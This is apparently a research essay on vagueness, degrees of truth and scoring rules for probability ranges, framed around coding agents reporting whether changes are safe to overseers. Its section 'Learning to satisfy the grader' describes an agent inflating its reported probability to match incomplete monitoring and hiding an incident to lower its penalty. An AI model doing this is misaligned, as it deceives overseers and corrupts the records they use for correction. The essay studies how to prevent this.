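A probabilist could instead ask which of the available models is closest to the truth, but the resulting probabilities still don't rank the models by accuracy. Suppose the models are a flat Earth, a spherical Earth and a slightly squashed sphere. The squashed sphere is closest, so it gets a probability near 1 and the other two get almost nothing, even though the sphere is wrong by only about 0.3% of the Earth's radius. Coding agents also give explanations that are nearly right. If an agent blames the database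 for a slow checkout, and the database causes 80% of the delay, the explanation is mostly true. But if the agent reported this as "0.8", an engineer who read it as a probability would think there was a one in five chance that the database caused none of the delay.

Ngo thinks that degrees of truth belong to whole models rather than to single sentences. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and "every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre" is exactly true. Together they imply that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which is plainly false because the Earth has mountains. Ngo later used this example against probabilists, arguing that someone who gives the first sentence a probability of 0.8 to 0.9 and is certain of the second must give the conclusion at least as high a probability as the first.

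But ordinary fuzzy logic has the same trouble. In *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, the philosopher Rosanna Keefe (2016) gives a common rule for "if A then B": its degree is 1 minus the amount by which B's degree falls below A's. If the whole conditional is completely true, B must be at least as true as A, so if the premise is true to degree 0.85, the conclusion must still be true to at least 0.85. The example therefore counts against fuzzy logic as much as against probability, though it does support Ngo's move to models. On that approach, the equal distances are an exact fact about the model. How well the model fits the Earth is a separate matter, and the fit is good enough for astronomy but poor for choosing where to ski.

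Ngo conceded that he could not say, even in principle, what makes a claim true to one percentage rather than another. Karl Popper's attempt to define closeness to the truth failed for technical reasons. Machine learning researchers measure a model's prediction errors, but the result depends heavily on the data they choose. Ngo thought the most promising approach was Garrabrant induction, in which simple programs trade on claims and the successful ones grow rich, so that a program's wealth might measure how near it is to the truth. He later regretted opening the essay with degrees of truth, because most formal accounts of them seemed useless to him and his real point was about models. His follow-up, *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology*, proposes a formalisation through Garrabrant induction, according to the news aggregator Pulse Augur. There is not yet an agreed scale for the degrees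 of truth that an agent might report to its overseer.

### Wentworth's hidden variables

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that degrees of truth leave out the interesting part of the problem. People use context to choose among several readings of "large", and a single number for how true the sentence is doesn't show which reading applies. For the store, the useful quantity is the size of the error in metres.

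Wentworth would keep probability and add a hidden variable for what the speaker meant. The essay *Evaluating the truth of statements in a world of ambiguous language* works through a case in which a sentence means "the man is sinking" if it is English and "the man is pensive" if it is bad German. Say the listener is 90% sure that the sentence is English, 80% sure that the man is sinking, and 30% sure that he is pensive. The probability that the sentence is true is then

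0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

An agent could do the same with two readings of "safe to merge", but it would usually do better to ask the overseer which one they meant.

Ngo answered with a case where asking doesn't help. A friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. By then, people might have altered their genes until they are a different species, uploaded their minds to computers, or frozen themselves to be revived later. The friend has never thought about whether any of these would count as extinction, so there is no fact about whether the original sentence covered them.

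Wentworth accepted that the hidden variable might stay uncertain even for someone who knew the complete physical state of the world, including the friend's brain. He compared it to temperature in a simple model of a gas, where the temperature sets how widely the particles' velocities vary. Someone who knows every velocity can still only estimate the temperature. With 20,000 velocity measurements, the estimate would have a spread of about 1%, and nothing else in the model could narrow it.

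This is mathematically consistent, but it gives up much of what made single probabilities attractive. If an agent gives a 0.6 probability that "extinct" covers uploaded minds, we can't observe any event that would prove the number wrong, or use a record of such reports to check whether they are calibrated. The hidden variable is as hard to check as a degree of truth. The gas comparison is also imperfect, because the spread in temperature shrinks as the number of particles grows, whereas more facts about the friend may not narrow the meaning of "extinct" at all.

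In practice, people often avoid the problem by changing the question. A commenter on *Evaluating the truth of statements in a world of ambiguous language* compares this to a digital circuit. Anything more than 90% an eggplant counts as an eggplant, anything less than 10% doesn't, and anything in between is a signal to stop and ask what the answer is for. Someone checking whether a roommate has food can ask whether the object is edible instead of whether it is an eggplant. Another commenter objects that the cut-offs are arbitrary and that words such as "large" and "risky" often fall in the middle. "Safe" is surely one of those words, so an overseer who followed this advice would often have to stop and ask.

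### Demski's defence

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, defended fuzzy logic as a step in the right direction, though not as exactly correct. He argued that vagueness isn't only a failure of communication, because an idea like baldness has no precise boundary even in people's minds. People can still reason with it. If Sid has less hair than Jeff, anyone who calls Jeff bald has to call Sid bald too. A degree of truth records this order, and the context determines how high the degree must be for someone to count as bald. Demski admitted that this covers only contexts that make a single standard stricter or looser, so it wouldn't help with the eggplant example.

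He also argued from the sentence "this sentence is false". If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. If truth comes in degrees, the sentence's value v must equal 1 − v, so v is 0.5 and there is no contradiction. Adding only the value one half isn't enough, because the sentence "this sentence is either false or half true" still leads to a contradiction. If that sentence is true, it is neither false nor half true, so it can't be true. If it is false or half true, it describes itself correctly and should be true.

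The logician Jan Łukasiewicz allowed sentences to have any truth value from 0 to 1. Self-referring sentences can then have consistent values, as long as small changes in a sentence's value never make the value of a claim about it jump. Let f(v) be the value a self-referring sentence should have if we assume its value is v. The difference f(v) − v is at least 0 when v is 0, and at most 0 when v is 1. If f has no jumps, the difference must equal 0 for some v from 0 to 1, and that v is a consistent value for the sentence.

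However, the logic can't express "has a truth value of exactly 0", which jumps from true to false when the value rises above 0. English can express it, so the paradox returns in "this sentence has a truth value of exactly 0". Demski mostly relies on the philosopher Hartry Field, who developed a more complex logic to deal with such cases. The argument gives a reason for values between true and false, but "safe to merge" doesn't refer to its own truth. An overseer could accept Demski's account of the paradox and still hold that every change is either safe or not.

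### A degree as the chance of passing a threshold

Probabilists can often translate a degree of truth into their own terms. In 1966, Loginov proposed to Zadeh that it be read as the chance that a competent speaker would apply the word. The idea goes back at least to 1907. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, the mathematician Émile Borel argued that year that it is a mistake to demand a yes or no answer about whether something is a heap. He proposed using a smooth curve from probability theory to describe how people's judgements change as grains are added.

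The other translation, given in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treats "tall" as meaning "taller than t", where t is a threshold that the word doesn't specify. The degree to which someone is tall is then the probability that their height exceeds t.

Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, imagines a witness to a robbery who calls the suspect short to degree 0.6, and asks what a police officer could infer from the number. Suppose the number is the probability that the suspect's height is below the threshold for being short, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 160 to 170 centimetres. The officer can then infer that the suspect is 164 centimetres tall. An accomplice of 167 centimetres would be short with probability 0.3.

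The suspect and the accomplice are both short only if the threshold is above 167, which has probability 0.3. At least one is short if it is above 164, which has probability 0.6. The fuzzy min and max rules give the same two numbers, which follow from ordinary probability because both claims depend on the same threshold. Demski's point about Jeff and Sid follows too, since any threshold that makes the accomplice short also makes the suspect short.

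The agreement does not extend to contradictions. The suspect cannot be on both sides of a single threshold, so "the suspect is short and not short" has probability 0, while the fuzzy rule gives 0.4. Lawry resolves this disagreement by using two thresholds. A person below the lower one is absolutely short, a person above the upper one is absolutely not short, and anyone in between is a borderline case, whom a witness could call short without committing perjury. Lawry defines a claim's degree of truth as the midpoint between the probability that it is absolutely true and the probability that it is not absolutely false.

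If the suspect has a 0.2 chance of being absolutely short and is otherwise borderline, the degree of "short" is (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. "Short and not short" is never absolutely true, but it is borderline with probability 0.8, so its degree is 0.4, as in fuzzy logic. Lawry proves that the min and max rules hold for every sentence in his logical language when the only uncertainty is about how vague the words are. Some people may accept such contradictions. Lawry describes an experiment by Ripley in which participants rated sentences like "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square" against pictures. The results were somewhat inconclusive, but participants seemed more willing to agree in borderline cases.

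The translation can also help explain why people use vague words. *Explaining vague language* (2024) discusses a Bayesian model in which speakers use vagueness to communicate the shape of their uncertainty. Someone who says the store is "around 500 metres away" conveys that distances close to that are likely too, which a bare "500 metres" doesn't.

It is harder to say what the threshold is. A commenter on *Evaluating the truth of statements in a world of ambiguous language* says that if he claimed a store was 500 metres away, he would count himself right at 500.001 metres and wrong at 10 metres, but that for some distances in between there would be no fact about whether he had meant to include them. He asks what a probabilist would be uncertain about in those cases. Some philosophers, called epistemicists, answer that every vague word has a real boundary that nobody can find. Watson (2026)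 defends a revised version of this view in which the pattern of true and false along the scale is irregular, which Watson thinks we should expect if meaning depends on use. On that version there is no single threshold, so the derivation of the min rule no longer works.

Another answer is to consider every reasonable way of making a vague word precise and calculate the share under which the claim is true. This doesn't require a hidden fact about which way is correct. Keefe, who prefers this approach, treats the share as a tool that sometimes helps to model beliefs, and doesn't call it a degree of truth. Someone also has to decide which ways are reasonable and how much weight to give each one.

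The version based on speakers has a different problem, because the share of yes answers measures how far speakers disagree, and speakers can agree completely that something is only partly true. All 100 engineers in a company might think a change is safe apart from one misleading message. If a survey forces them to answer yes or no, all 100 might answer yes, and the share would be 1 despite the flaw. Keefe points out that people faced with a borderline case often refuse to answer, or say that someone is "tall-ish".

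Degrees of truth also avoid a sudden jump from true to false. The philosopher Nicholas Smith thinks a word like "bald" is vague because people with very similar hair must be very similar in how true it is to call them bald (Williams 2011, *Nicholas JJ Smith*). With any threshold, one hair makes the difference between true and false. But assigning one man exactly 0.60 and another exactly 0.61 also draws a line between them.

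### Belief as expected degree of truth

A claim can be both vague and uncertain. An agent may not know how much a change will slow the payment page, and each possible delay makes "the page is fast" true to a different degree. Smith proposes that the agent's degree of belief should be the expected degree of truth, which is the average of the possible degrees, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 0.8 chance of a delay that leaves the page fast to degree 0.7, and a 0.2 chance of one that leaves it fast to degree 0.2, the result is

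0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6

Smith argues that a degree of belief is an expected truth value, which is the average of a claim's possible degrees of truth, weighted by how probable each one is. This equals the ordinary probability if the claim must be either true or false, and the claim's degree of truth if the agent knows all the facts. Smith thinks uncertainty and partial truth have to combine into one degree of belief because a belief is a tendency to act. Someone who meets a dog may be unsure of the facts about it, and the dog may be dangerous only to some degree, but the person can't both back away slowly and run.

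*Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions* (Milne, 2009) supports the formula with a version of de Finetti's betting argument. The bets pay more the truer the claim is, so a ticket worth up to $1 pays 70 cents if the claim is true to degree 0.7. Suppose "the page is fast" could have degree 0, 0.5 or 1, and a bettor gives these probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The expected degree is 0.65. If the bettor would pay 75 cents for the ticket, an opponent can sell it to her and then buy two ordinary bets from her at prices she considers fair. One costs 15 cents and pays 50 cents if the degree is 0.5, and the other costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the degree is 1. The two bets cost the opponent 65 cents and pay him exactly what he owes on the ticket, whatever the degree, so he keeps 10 cents.

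The argument shows how to average degrees of truth, but not where the degrees come from. Milne's proof works for several fuzzy logics with different rules for "and". If two claims are each half true, the min rule makes their conjunction true to degree 0.5, multiplying the degrees gives 0.25, and Łukasiewicz's version gives 0. A bettor could follow any of these rules without facing a sure loss. The argument also requires someone to settle the bets. Keefe thinks nobody could, and Smith himself advises against placing ordinary bets on borderline claims.

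Keefe also objects that Smith's formula leaves no room for people to judge the same facts differently. If Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, but Bob is more willing than Cam to call him tall, the formula still gives them the same degree of belief that he is tall, equal to the statement's actual degree of truth. The obvious fix is to use each person's own estimate of the degree of truth. That would suit a language model, which can report only its own estimate.

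Compound claims cause more trouble. People readily agree that a patch of colour on the border between red and orange is red or orange. On Smith's view, "it is red or orange" can be no truer than the truer of its two parts, which might have degree 0.5. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington uses degrees that combine like probabilities. If "red" and "orange" each have degree 0.5 and exclude each other, "red or orange" has degree 1, as it should. According to the chapter *Verities and truth-values*, Edgington denies that her degrees, which she calls verities, are new truth values, and thinks that they and the classical true and false describe a single phenomenon in two compatible ways. The chapter disputes both points. Her degrees are practical for an overseer because they follow rules that statisticians already know.

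### A known flaw and a possible failure

Keefe adapts another example from Edgington. Someone who wants coffee may not want a drink halfway between coffee and tea, but might happily take a cup that has an even chance of being coffee. The person prefers the second cup even though both are coffee to an expected degree of 0.5.

Suppose an overseer must choose between two changes to the payment page. The first has one known flaw, a misleading message that will certainly cause a loss of 1. The second has no known flaw but has a 5% chance of a failure that causes a loss of 20. The expected loss is 1 in both cases. If the agent measures safety on a linear scale, where no loss is completely safe and a loss of 20 is completely unsafe, then "this change is safe" is true to degree 0.95 for the first change. The second change has a 0.95 chance of being completely safe and is otherwise completely unsafe,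 so the expected degree of truth is also 0.95.

That number is enough to choose between merging immediately and ordering a full review for 2. Merging costs 20 × (1 − 0.95) = 1 on average either way, so the overseer should merge. But suppose an engineer can also correct the message for 0.4, or investigate the possible failure for 0.3 and then spend another 2 if there is something to fix.

| Action | Known flaw | 5% chance of failure |
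|---|---|---|
| Merge as it is | 1 | 1 |
| Correct the message | 0.4 | No message to correct |
| Investigate the possible failure | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The overseer should repair the flawed change and investigate the risky one. Investigating the flawed change would only add 0.3 to the loss from a flaw that the agent has already found. An overseer who sees "0.95" for both can't tell which to repair and which to investigate. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) makes the same kind of objection to Smith, with an example in which two rational people have identical preferences and the same overall degree of belief but make different decisions. Keefe also concludes that a summed figure is of little use without its components. An agent could supply much of the missing information by also reporting whether more testing might change the number, which is possible only for the risky change.

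Numbers that merge degrees of truth with probabilities are also hard to combine, because the two follow different rules for "and". If two claims are each true to degree 0.5, the min rule always gives their conjunction a degree of 0.5, whereas if each has a probability of 0.5, the probability of their conjunction can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

The gap between combined degrees of truth and combined probabilities grows with the number of claims. An agent might split a large change into ten parts and report 0.9 for the safety of each. If these are degrees of truth, the whole change is safe to degree 0.9 under the min rule. If they are independent probabilities, the chance that all ten parts are safe is only about 0.35. With expected degrees of truth, the overseer can't tell which calculation to use, because each 0.9 could reflect a small known flaw, a one in ten chance of disaster, or some of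 both.

The simplest remedy is to report the two numbers separately. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer holds that people have two kinds of partial belief, one that comes from ordinary uncertainty and obeys the laws of probability, and one that comes from vagueness and doesn't. An agent that applied this distinction would report that the probability of no outage is 0.99 and that the change is safe to degree 0.7.

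The second number may still be unnecessary. *Vagueness and Decision* considers the view that what a person should rationally do depends only on their attitudes to precise claims. On that view, the overseer needs to know that the refund page shows the wrong error message and that few customers will see it, and gains nothing from also hearing "safe to degree 0.7". This seems right for the payment page, since an agent that knows about a flaw can report it directly.

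Other goals don't break down so easily into precise claims. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, argues that it can be rational to care about some vague things for their own sake, and gives truth as an example. An overseer might likewise want readable code without wanting any particular line length or number of comments. If an agent reports that the code is "readable to degree 0.7", a list of measurements wouldn't replace that judgement, but the overseer still needs examples of what the agent counts as 0.7.

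## Can honest reports be rewarded?

A developer can train a model to report single probabilities honestly by using the Brier score to compare each report with what happened, because the model minimizes its expected score only by reporting what it believes. Training also shapes how a model reports ranges and degrees of truth, so these need an equivalent scoring method. If they can't be scored against outcomes, the reward has to come from something else, such as a rater's judgment of whether "0.45 to 0.95" looks sensible. A model trained on those judgments learns which ranges raters like, which may have little to do with how much evidence the model has.

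### The empty range

Seidenfeld and colleagues began with a natural extension of the Brier score. The forecaster reports a lower probability p and an upper probability q. If the event happens, the penalty is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, the penalty is p². The penalty therefore depends only on the end of the range that is closer to the truth.

Suppose a range of probability is penalized by the squared distance from its nearest end to the outcome, which is 1 if a code change is fine and 0 if it causes an incident. A coding agent that reports the change is safe with probability 0.45 to 0.95 gets a penalty of 0.0025 if the change is fine and 0.2025 if it causes an incident. If the agent reports 0 to 1, the penalty is zero in both cases, so no other report can score better, even though this one gives the overseer no information.

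The score can still expose ranges that don't fit together. Suppose exactly one of three diagnoses of a bug is right, and an agent gives each a probability of 0.10 to 0.35. If two of them have probabilities of at most 0.35, the third must have at least 0.30, so the lower ends are too low. The agent's total penalty is 0.4425 whichever diagnosis is right. If it had given each diagnosis the equally wide range of 0.25 to 0.50, its penalty would have been only 0.375. This is de Finetti's argument again, but it works only if the agent isn't allowed to widen its ranges.

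The obvious repair is to penalize width, and Seidenfeld and colleagues tried adding the full width, q − p, to the penalty. The penalty for reporting 0.25 to 0.75 is then 0.5625 whatever happens, while the penalty for a plain 0.5 is 0.25, so an agent whose real range is 0.25 to 0.75 would hide it and report 0.5. Adding only a quarter of the width lowers the penalty for 0.25 to 0.75 to 0.1875, which is less than the 0.25 for either 0.5 or 0 to 1. An agent with that range would then report it, but so would an agent whose real range is 0.4 to 0.6 and an agent that believes exactly 0.5, so the reported width depends on the size of the added penalty and not on the agent's evidence.

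### Why no numerical score works

Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no continuous score that gives a single number can be strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the penalty depends only on the report and on whether the event happened, and that a small change in the report changes the penalty only slightly. It also assumes that the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty when the range is a single probability, and that the forecaster may choose one report over another if it does at least as well whether or not the event happens. Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, satisfies both assumptions about the forecaster.

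A simple case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose single probabilities receive the usual Brier penalty, so a report of 0.5 is penalized by 0.25 whatever happens. The developer wants a report of 0.4 to 0.6 to receive the same penalty in both outcomes too. If that penalty is less than 0.25, an agent that believes exactly 0.5 will report the range instead. If it is more than 0.25, an agent that really has the range will report 0.5. If it is exactly 0.25, neither agent has a reason to prefer the honest report.

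Penalizing a range differently depending on whether the event happens doesn't help. Each report can be plotted as a point, with its penalty if the event happens on one axis and its penalty if it doesn't on the other. Assuming the penalties change continuously with the reported probability, the single probabilities from 0 to 1 form an unbroken curve, and the point for any range must lie on the curve or on one side of it. If it lies on the side with lower penalties, the range does better than some single probability, and an agent that holds exactly that probability will report the range instead. If it lies on the side with higher penalties, some single probability does at least as well as the range in both outcomes, so an agent with the range has no need to report it. If it lies on the curve, the range and some single probability receive the same penalties.

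*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) sets a stricter requirement and reaches a more negative result. It requires an honest report to score at least as well on average as any other report, under every probability in the agent's range. Suppose one agent believes the probability is exactly 0.7 and another knows nothing. Under a probability of 0.7, the first agent's honest report, "0.7", must score at least as well as "0 to 1". The second agent's honest report is "0 to 1", and since that range includes 0.7, it must score at least as well as "0.7" under the same probability. The two reports must therefore have the same average score, even though only one is informative. The paper extends the argument to other ranges and concludes that only a scoring rule that gives every report the same score could satisfy the requirement.

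### Giving up the single number

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler examined which assumption a defender of ranges could drop. They were studying the accuracy of beliefs rather than how to pay forecasters, but the mathematics is the same. Dropping continuity doesn't help, because the penalty would have to jump almost everywhere, so a tiny change to a range could change the penalty sharply. Giving reports such as 0 to 1 an infinite penalty doesn't help either, because their proof already allows for infinite penalties. A defender must therefore give up either scoring with a single number or the requirement that an honest report score better than any other.

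James Joyce would give up measuring a belief's accuracy with a single number. He suggests that if a belief is a range of probabilities, its distance from the truth may be indeterminate too. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that people with exact beliefs are in the same position. Someone who is right about the rain in Seattle but thinks that Munich is in northern Germany has no single degree of accuracy until somebody decides how much each subject matters.

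Seidenfeld and colleagues also give up the single number, by ranking two penalties in order of priority:

| Penalty for | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The lower end, p | (1 − p)² | 1 + p² |
| The upper end, q | 1 + (1 − q)² | q² |

The extra 1 makes a maximin agent report the correct end of its range. For the lower end, the bad outcome is that the event doesn't happen, so the agent's worst case is its lowest probability. If that probability is 0.45, the worst expected penalty for reporting p is 1 + p² − 0.9p, which is smallest when p is 0.45. By the same reasoning, the agent reports its highest probability as the upper end.

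Adding the two penalties can favor a dishonest report. An agent that knows nothing receives a total penalty of 2 for honestly reporting a range of 0 to 1, but only 1.5 for reporting 0.5 at both ends. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore have the agent compare reports by one penalty and use the other only to break ties. Under that ranking, honesty is the unique best policy for a maximin agent.

Developers would find this hard to use. Reinforcement learning maximizes a single reward, and a penalty that counts only in an exact tie adds nothing to that reward. Training the two ends of the range separately also fails, because ordinary training lowers the average penalty rather than the worst-case penalty. Over many similar cases, each penalty's average is lowest when the report equals the observed frequency, so both ends would move to that frequency and the range would shrink to a single number.

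In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues keep an ordinary proper score but ask the forecaster for every probability it would be willing to report. If the forecaster follows Levi's rule of E-admissibility, which permits any option that is best under some probability in its credal set, the list is exactly that set, even if the set has gaps. For example, if a factory makes only coins that land heads a quarter or three quarters of the time, the list for one of its coins contains only 0.25 and 0.75.

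However, the score does not reward the agent for completing the list. A maximin agent would also give only one number. Under the Brier score, it would report 0.5 if its range contains 0.5, and otherwise the end of the range nearest to 0.5. An agent with a range of 0.45 to 0.95 would report 0.5, and one with a range of 0.6 to 0.8 would report 0.6.

### Settling for less than strict honesty

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to keep each score a single number and require only that an honest report be one of the best available. They prove that if such a measure also meets some plausible conditions, for example that one range scores better than another if every number in it is closer to the truth, it must score each range as if it were one number inside it. A measure that used the midpoint would score the range 0 to 1 the same as 0.5. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler can accept this because they think the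 case for ranges depends on the quality of evidence and not on accuracy. But they concede that a midpoint score is useless to an experimenter who wants to find out what someone believes, and an overseer is in the same position.

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, accepts that scores for ranges will invite some tactical reports. A range commits its holder to accepting some bets, and his scores average two kinds of error, accepting bets that lose and passing up bets that win.

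A simple way to score a range uses tickets that pay 1 if a change is safe, on offer at every price from 0 to 1. An agent with a range buys the tickets priced below it, sells those priced above it and ignores the rest. If the score counts losses and missed gains equally, an agent that believes the probability of safety is exactly 0.5 does best to report 0.5. If the score counts losses four times as heavily, the same agent does best to report a range of 0.2 to 0.8.

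As with the fine for width, the developer's choice of weights influences the range the agent reports. Konek argues that this can be useful. A developer who thinks an agent is too timid could choose weights that encourage narrower ranges, while public health officials might want experts to report more cautiously than they otherwise would. He also points out that standard methods for training neural networks need a smooth numerical penalty, which a ranked pair of penalties doesn't provide. But his method for building a score that suits a given set of probabilities depends partly on two conjectures he didn't prove. An overseer who doesn't know whether the agent is timid or reckless also can't tell which weights would help.

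Ranges for measurable quantities are much easier to reward. Konek describes the interval score, which a group of American forecasters used to judge predictions of COVID-19 cases and deaths. The penalty is the width of the range, plus a multiple of the distance by which the true figure falls outside it. For ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, the multiple is 10. If an agent predicts that a change will slow a page by 20 to 60 milliseconds, the penalty is 40 if the true delay is within that range and 190 if the delay is 75. An agent with a single probability distribution over delays minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the range that leaves a 10% chance of a shorter delay and a 10% chance of a longer one.

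This is consistent with the theorem. The range of delays summarises one distribution, and the true delay can fall anywhere on the scale, whereas a yes-or-no event can only come out as 0 or 1. An overseer who can ask "how much slower?" instead of "is it fast enough?" can therefore reward an honest range. That range shows how widely the agent expects outcomes to vary, but it doesn't show any doubt the agent has about the probabilities.

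### When a good score hides a risk

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a forecaster by the decision its report leads to. The overseer applies maximin to the reported range, choosing the action with the best worst-case expected result, and the forecaster's penalty is the overseer's loss. The forecaster's overall score is its average penalty in the group of cases where it does worst. No report does better than the honest range, but others can do equally well. For the payment page, where the overseer merges only above 0.9, "0.45 to 0.95" and "0.6" both lead to a review and a penalty of 2.

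Fröhlich and Williamson also found that the best-scoring range is not always calibrated, although the best-scoring single probability is. To extend calibration to ranges, they imagine that the forecaster insures the overseer against losses, at a price equal to the worst average loss its report implies. A calibrated forecaster breaks even on this insurance in the group where it does worst.

Suppose an agent works for two shops, and an incident costs 20. At shop A, half the changes affect payments and have a 5% chance of causing an incident, and the other half have a 2% chance. At shop B, a tenth of the changes affect payments and have an 8% chance, and the rest have a 2.5% chance. A review costs 2, so both shops should accept every change without review. Their average losses per change are 0.70 at A and 0.61 at B.

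An agent that reports shop A's figures for both shops gets the best possible score, because its reports lead to the right decisions. But these figures imply an average loss of only 0.46 at shop B, so an insurer who relied on them would lose money there. Ranges of 5% to 8% and 2% to 2.5% would lead to the same decisions without understating the loss.

Fröhlich and Williamson found a similar pattern in American census data. Their models predicted whether people had jobs, treating each of the 50 states as a group. One method trained a model for each state and reported the set of all their predictions, while six others gave single probabilities. On new data, the set's loss in its worst state was higher than any other method's at three of the four cost ratios they tried. But the set almost never understated the losses, while the single probabilities sometimes understated them badly. A developer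 may therefore have to choose between rewarding reports that lead to good decisions and reports that state the risk reliably.

### A rule drawn at random

Singh and colleagues think the earlier attempts failed because they left out the overseer. An agent with a range can't tell which report is best until it knows how the overseer will combine the two ends. But if the overseer announces one fixed rule, the agent can misreport without penalty. For example, if the overseer always uses the midpoint, an agent whose range is 0.4 to 0.6 gets the same result from reporting 0.5, or 0 to 1, as from reporting the truth. Singh and colleagues prove that honesty also isn't the only best policy under any other single rule that respects the preferences that hold under every probability in the range.

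Their solution is to announce only a distribution over the rules. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The overseer tells the agent what each possible action would gain or lose, and promises it a fixed share of the result, perhaps with a fee on top.
2. The overseer announces that they will turn the range into one probability by weighting its two ends, and that they will draw the weights at random, with every split equally likely.
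3. The agent reports a range.
4. The overseer draws the weights, calculates the probability and takes the best action for it.
5. When the outcome is known, the agent receives its share.

Singh and colleagues simulated an agent with a range of 0.4 to 0.6. In that setting, the overseer's action is to pick a number from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared distance between that number and the outcome. The agent has to weigh its own range in the same way as the overseer. If the overseer puts a weight of 0.3 on the top end, the agent must judge the result as if its own probability were 0.46. The expected penalties, along with the average penalty the agent would actually pay, are:

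| Report | Expected by the agent, midpoint rule | Expected by the agent, random weights | Actually paid, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.253 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.333 |

With random weights, the honest range has the lowest expected penalty, because no false report avoids an extra penalty on every possible draw. If the reported range is too high by d at the bottom and by e at the top, the expected penalty rises by (d² + de + e²)/3, which is zero only when both errors are zero.

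The last column, which gives the average penalty over many draws, shows why this may not work in training. The average is the same whether or not the event happens. It is 0.250 for an agent that always reports 0.5 and 0.253 for an honest one, whose penalty is higher because the random weights make the overseer's action vary. Once we average over the draws, the mechanism is an ordinary numerical score, so the theorem applies again. The agent prefers honesty only if it judges each draw by the matching point in its own range. Reinforcement learning responds to the rewards a model receives, so it would push this agent towards 0.5.

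The mechanism is also demanding for the overseer, who must disclose the losses from their actions, the rules they might use and the chance of each rule. They must keep the drawn rule secret until the agent has reported, then follow it even when they dislike the result. For the payment page, a report of 0.45 to 0.95 would lead to a merge in about one draw in ten, although a cautious overseer would want a review every time.

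A choice between merging and reviewing is also too coarse to reward an honest range. Reports of 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.6 would both lead to a review on every draw, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the true one. The overseer would need an action they could adjust finely, such as the share of customers who receive a trial release.

### What a degree of truth could be scored against

When a model reports a degree of truth, no event settles what the right number was, so a developer who wants to score the report must first find something to compare it with.

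A developer could score a reported degree of truth against a measured consequence, such as the hours lost because of a change. If losing no hours counts as completely safe and losing 20 as completely unsafe, then a change that loses 6 hours is safe to degree 0.7. The developer could penalize the squared distance between the agent's report and that figure, and the agent would do best to report the figure it expects. But the agent would then be forecasting lost hours, and the overseer might as well ask for the number of hours.

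A developer could instead score reported degrees of truth against human judgement. Suppose ten engineers each rate the safety of a change from 0 to 1, and the developer penalizes the squared distance between the model's report and their average rating. The model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the average it expects. If it assigns equal probability to averages of 0.6 and 0.8, it should report 0.7. The report is then a forecast of ratings, which combines partial truth with uncertainty about what the engineers will say.

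Rewarding a model for matching people's ratings trains it to predict those ratings. Whether this is a problem depends on what a degree of truth is. On Loginov's interpretation, the degree to which a change is "safe" is the probability that a speaker would call it safe, so the overseer should want a forecast of how people would answer a yes-or-no survey. But if the degree is a fact about the change that people can get wrong, training on ratings teaches the model to repeat their mistakes. Suppose the model has found a flaw that the engineers overlooked. It considers the change safe to degree 0.4 but expects the engineers' average rating to be 0.9. If that forecast is right, the squared-error penalty would be 0.25 for an honest report of 0.4 and zero for a report of 0.9. The developer can reduce this problem by showing the engineers everything the model found before they rate the change, though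 they may still misjudge it.

The developer's choice of penalty also affects which report is rewarded. If three engineers give ratings of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, penalising the squared distance from each rating favours a report of about 0.67, the mean. Penalising the absolute distance favours 0.9, the median. The meaning of "safe" doesn't determine which of these is the degree of truth. A developer could instead ask for the probability that a randomly chosen engineer would rate the change above 0.8, and score the answer with the Brier score. This would reward an honest report, but of a single probability rather than a degree of truth.

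### Learning to satisfy the grader

Single probabilities are the easiest reports to reward, but even they depend on the record of outcomes. A strictly proper score rewards an agent for predicting what the record will show, and the record can be wrong. Suppose an agent believes that a change has a 0.5 chance of being safe, and knows that the company's monitoring misses 40% of incidents. The chance that the record will show no incident is

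0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

An agent that optimizes only its score will therefore report 0.7. But it might also be able to alter the record. If it has reported 0.7 and the change causes an incident, hiding the incident reduces its penalty from 0.49 to 0.09. The proof that honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty assumes that the agent can't influence the outcome, so it doesn't cover this case.

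Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, and models can learn to exploit flaws in how they are graded. A developer who trains a model on scored reports therefore has to make the record of outcomes accurate and keep the model from altering it.

The usual calibration check wouldn't reveal that the record is wrong. About 70% of the changes marked 0.7 would have no recorded incident, so the reports would look calibrated. To detect the error, the overseer would need to have engineers inspect a random sample of changes more thoroughly than the monitoring does, then compare the agent's reports with their findings.

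## What to report when a question has no single right answer

More thorough inspections can correct a record that has missed some incidents, but not one made up of people's conflicting opinions. Overseers often ask questions on which people disagree, such as whether an answer is helpful, a request is harmful or a change is safe. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline requests, and the raters disagreed most about those of middling to high harm. One such request asked which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm.

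### Why raters differ

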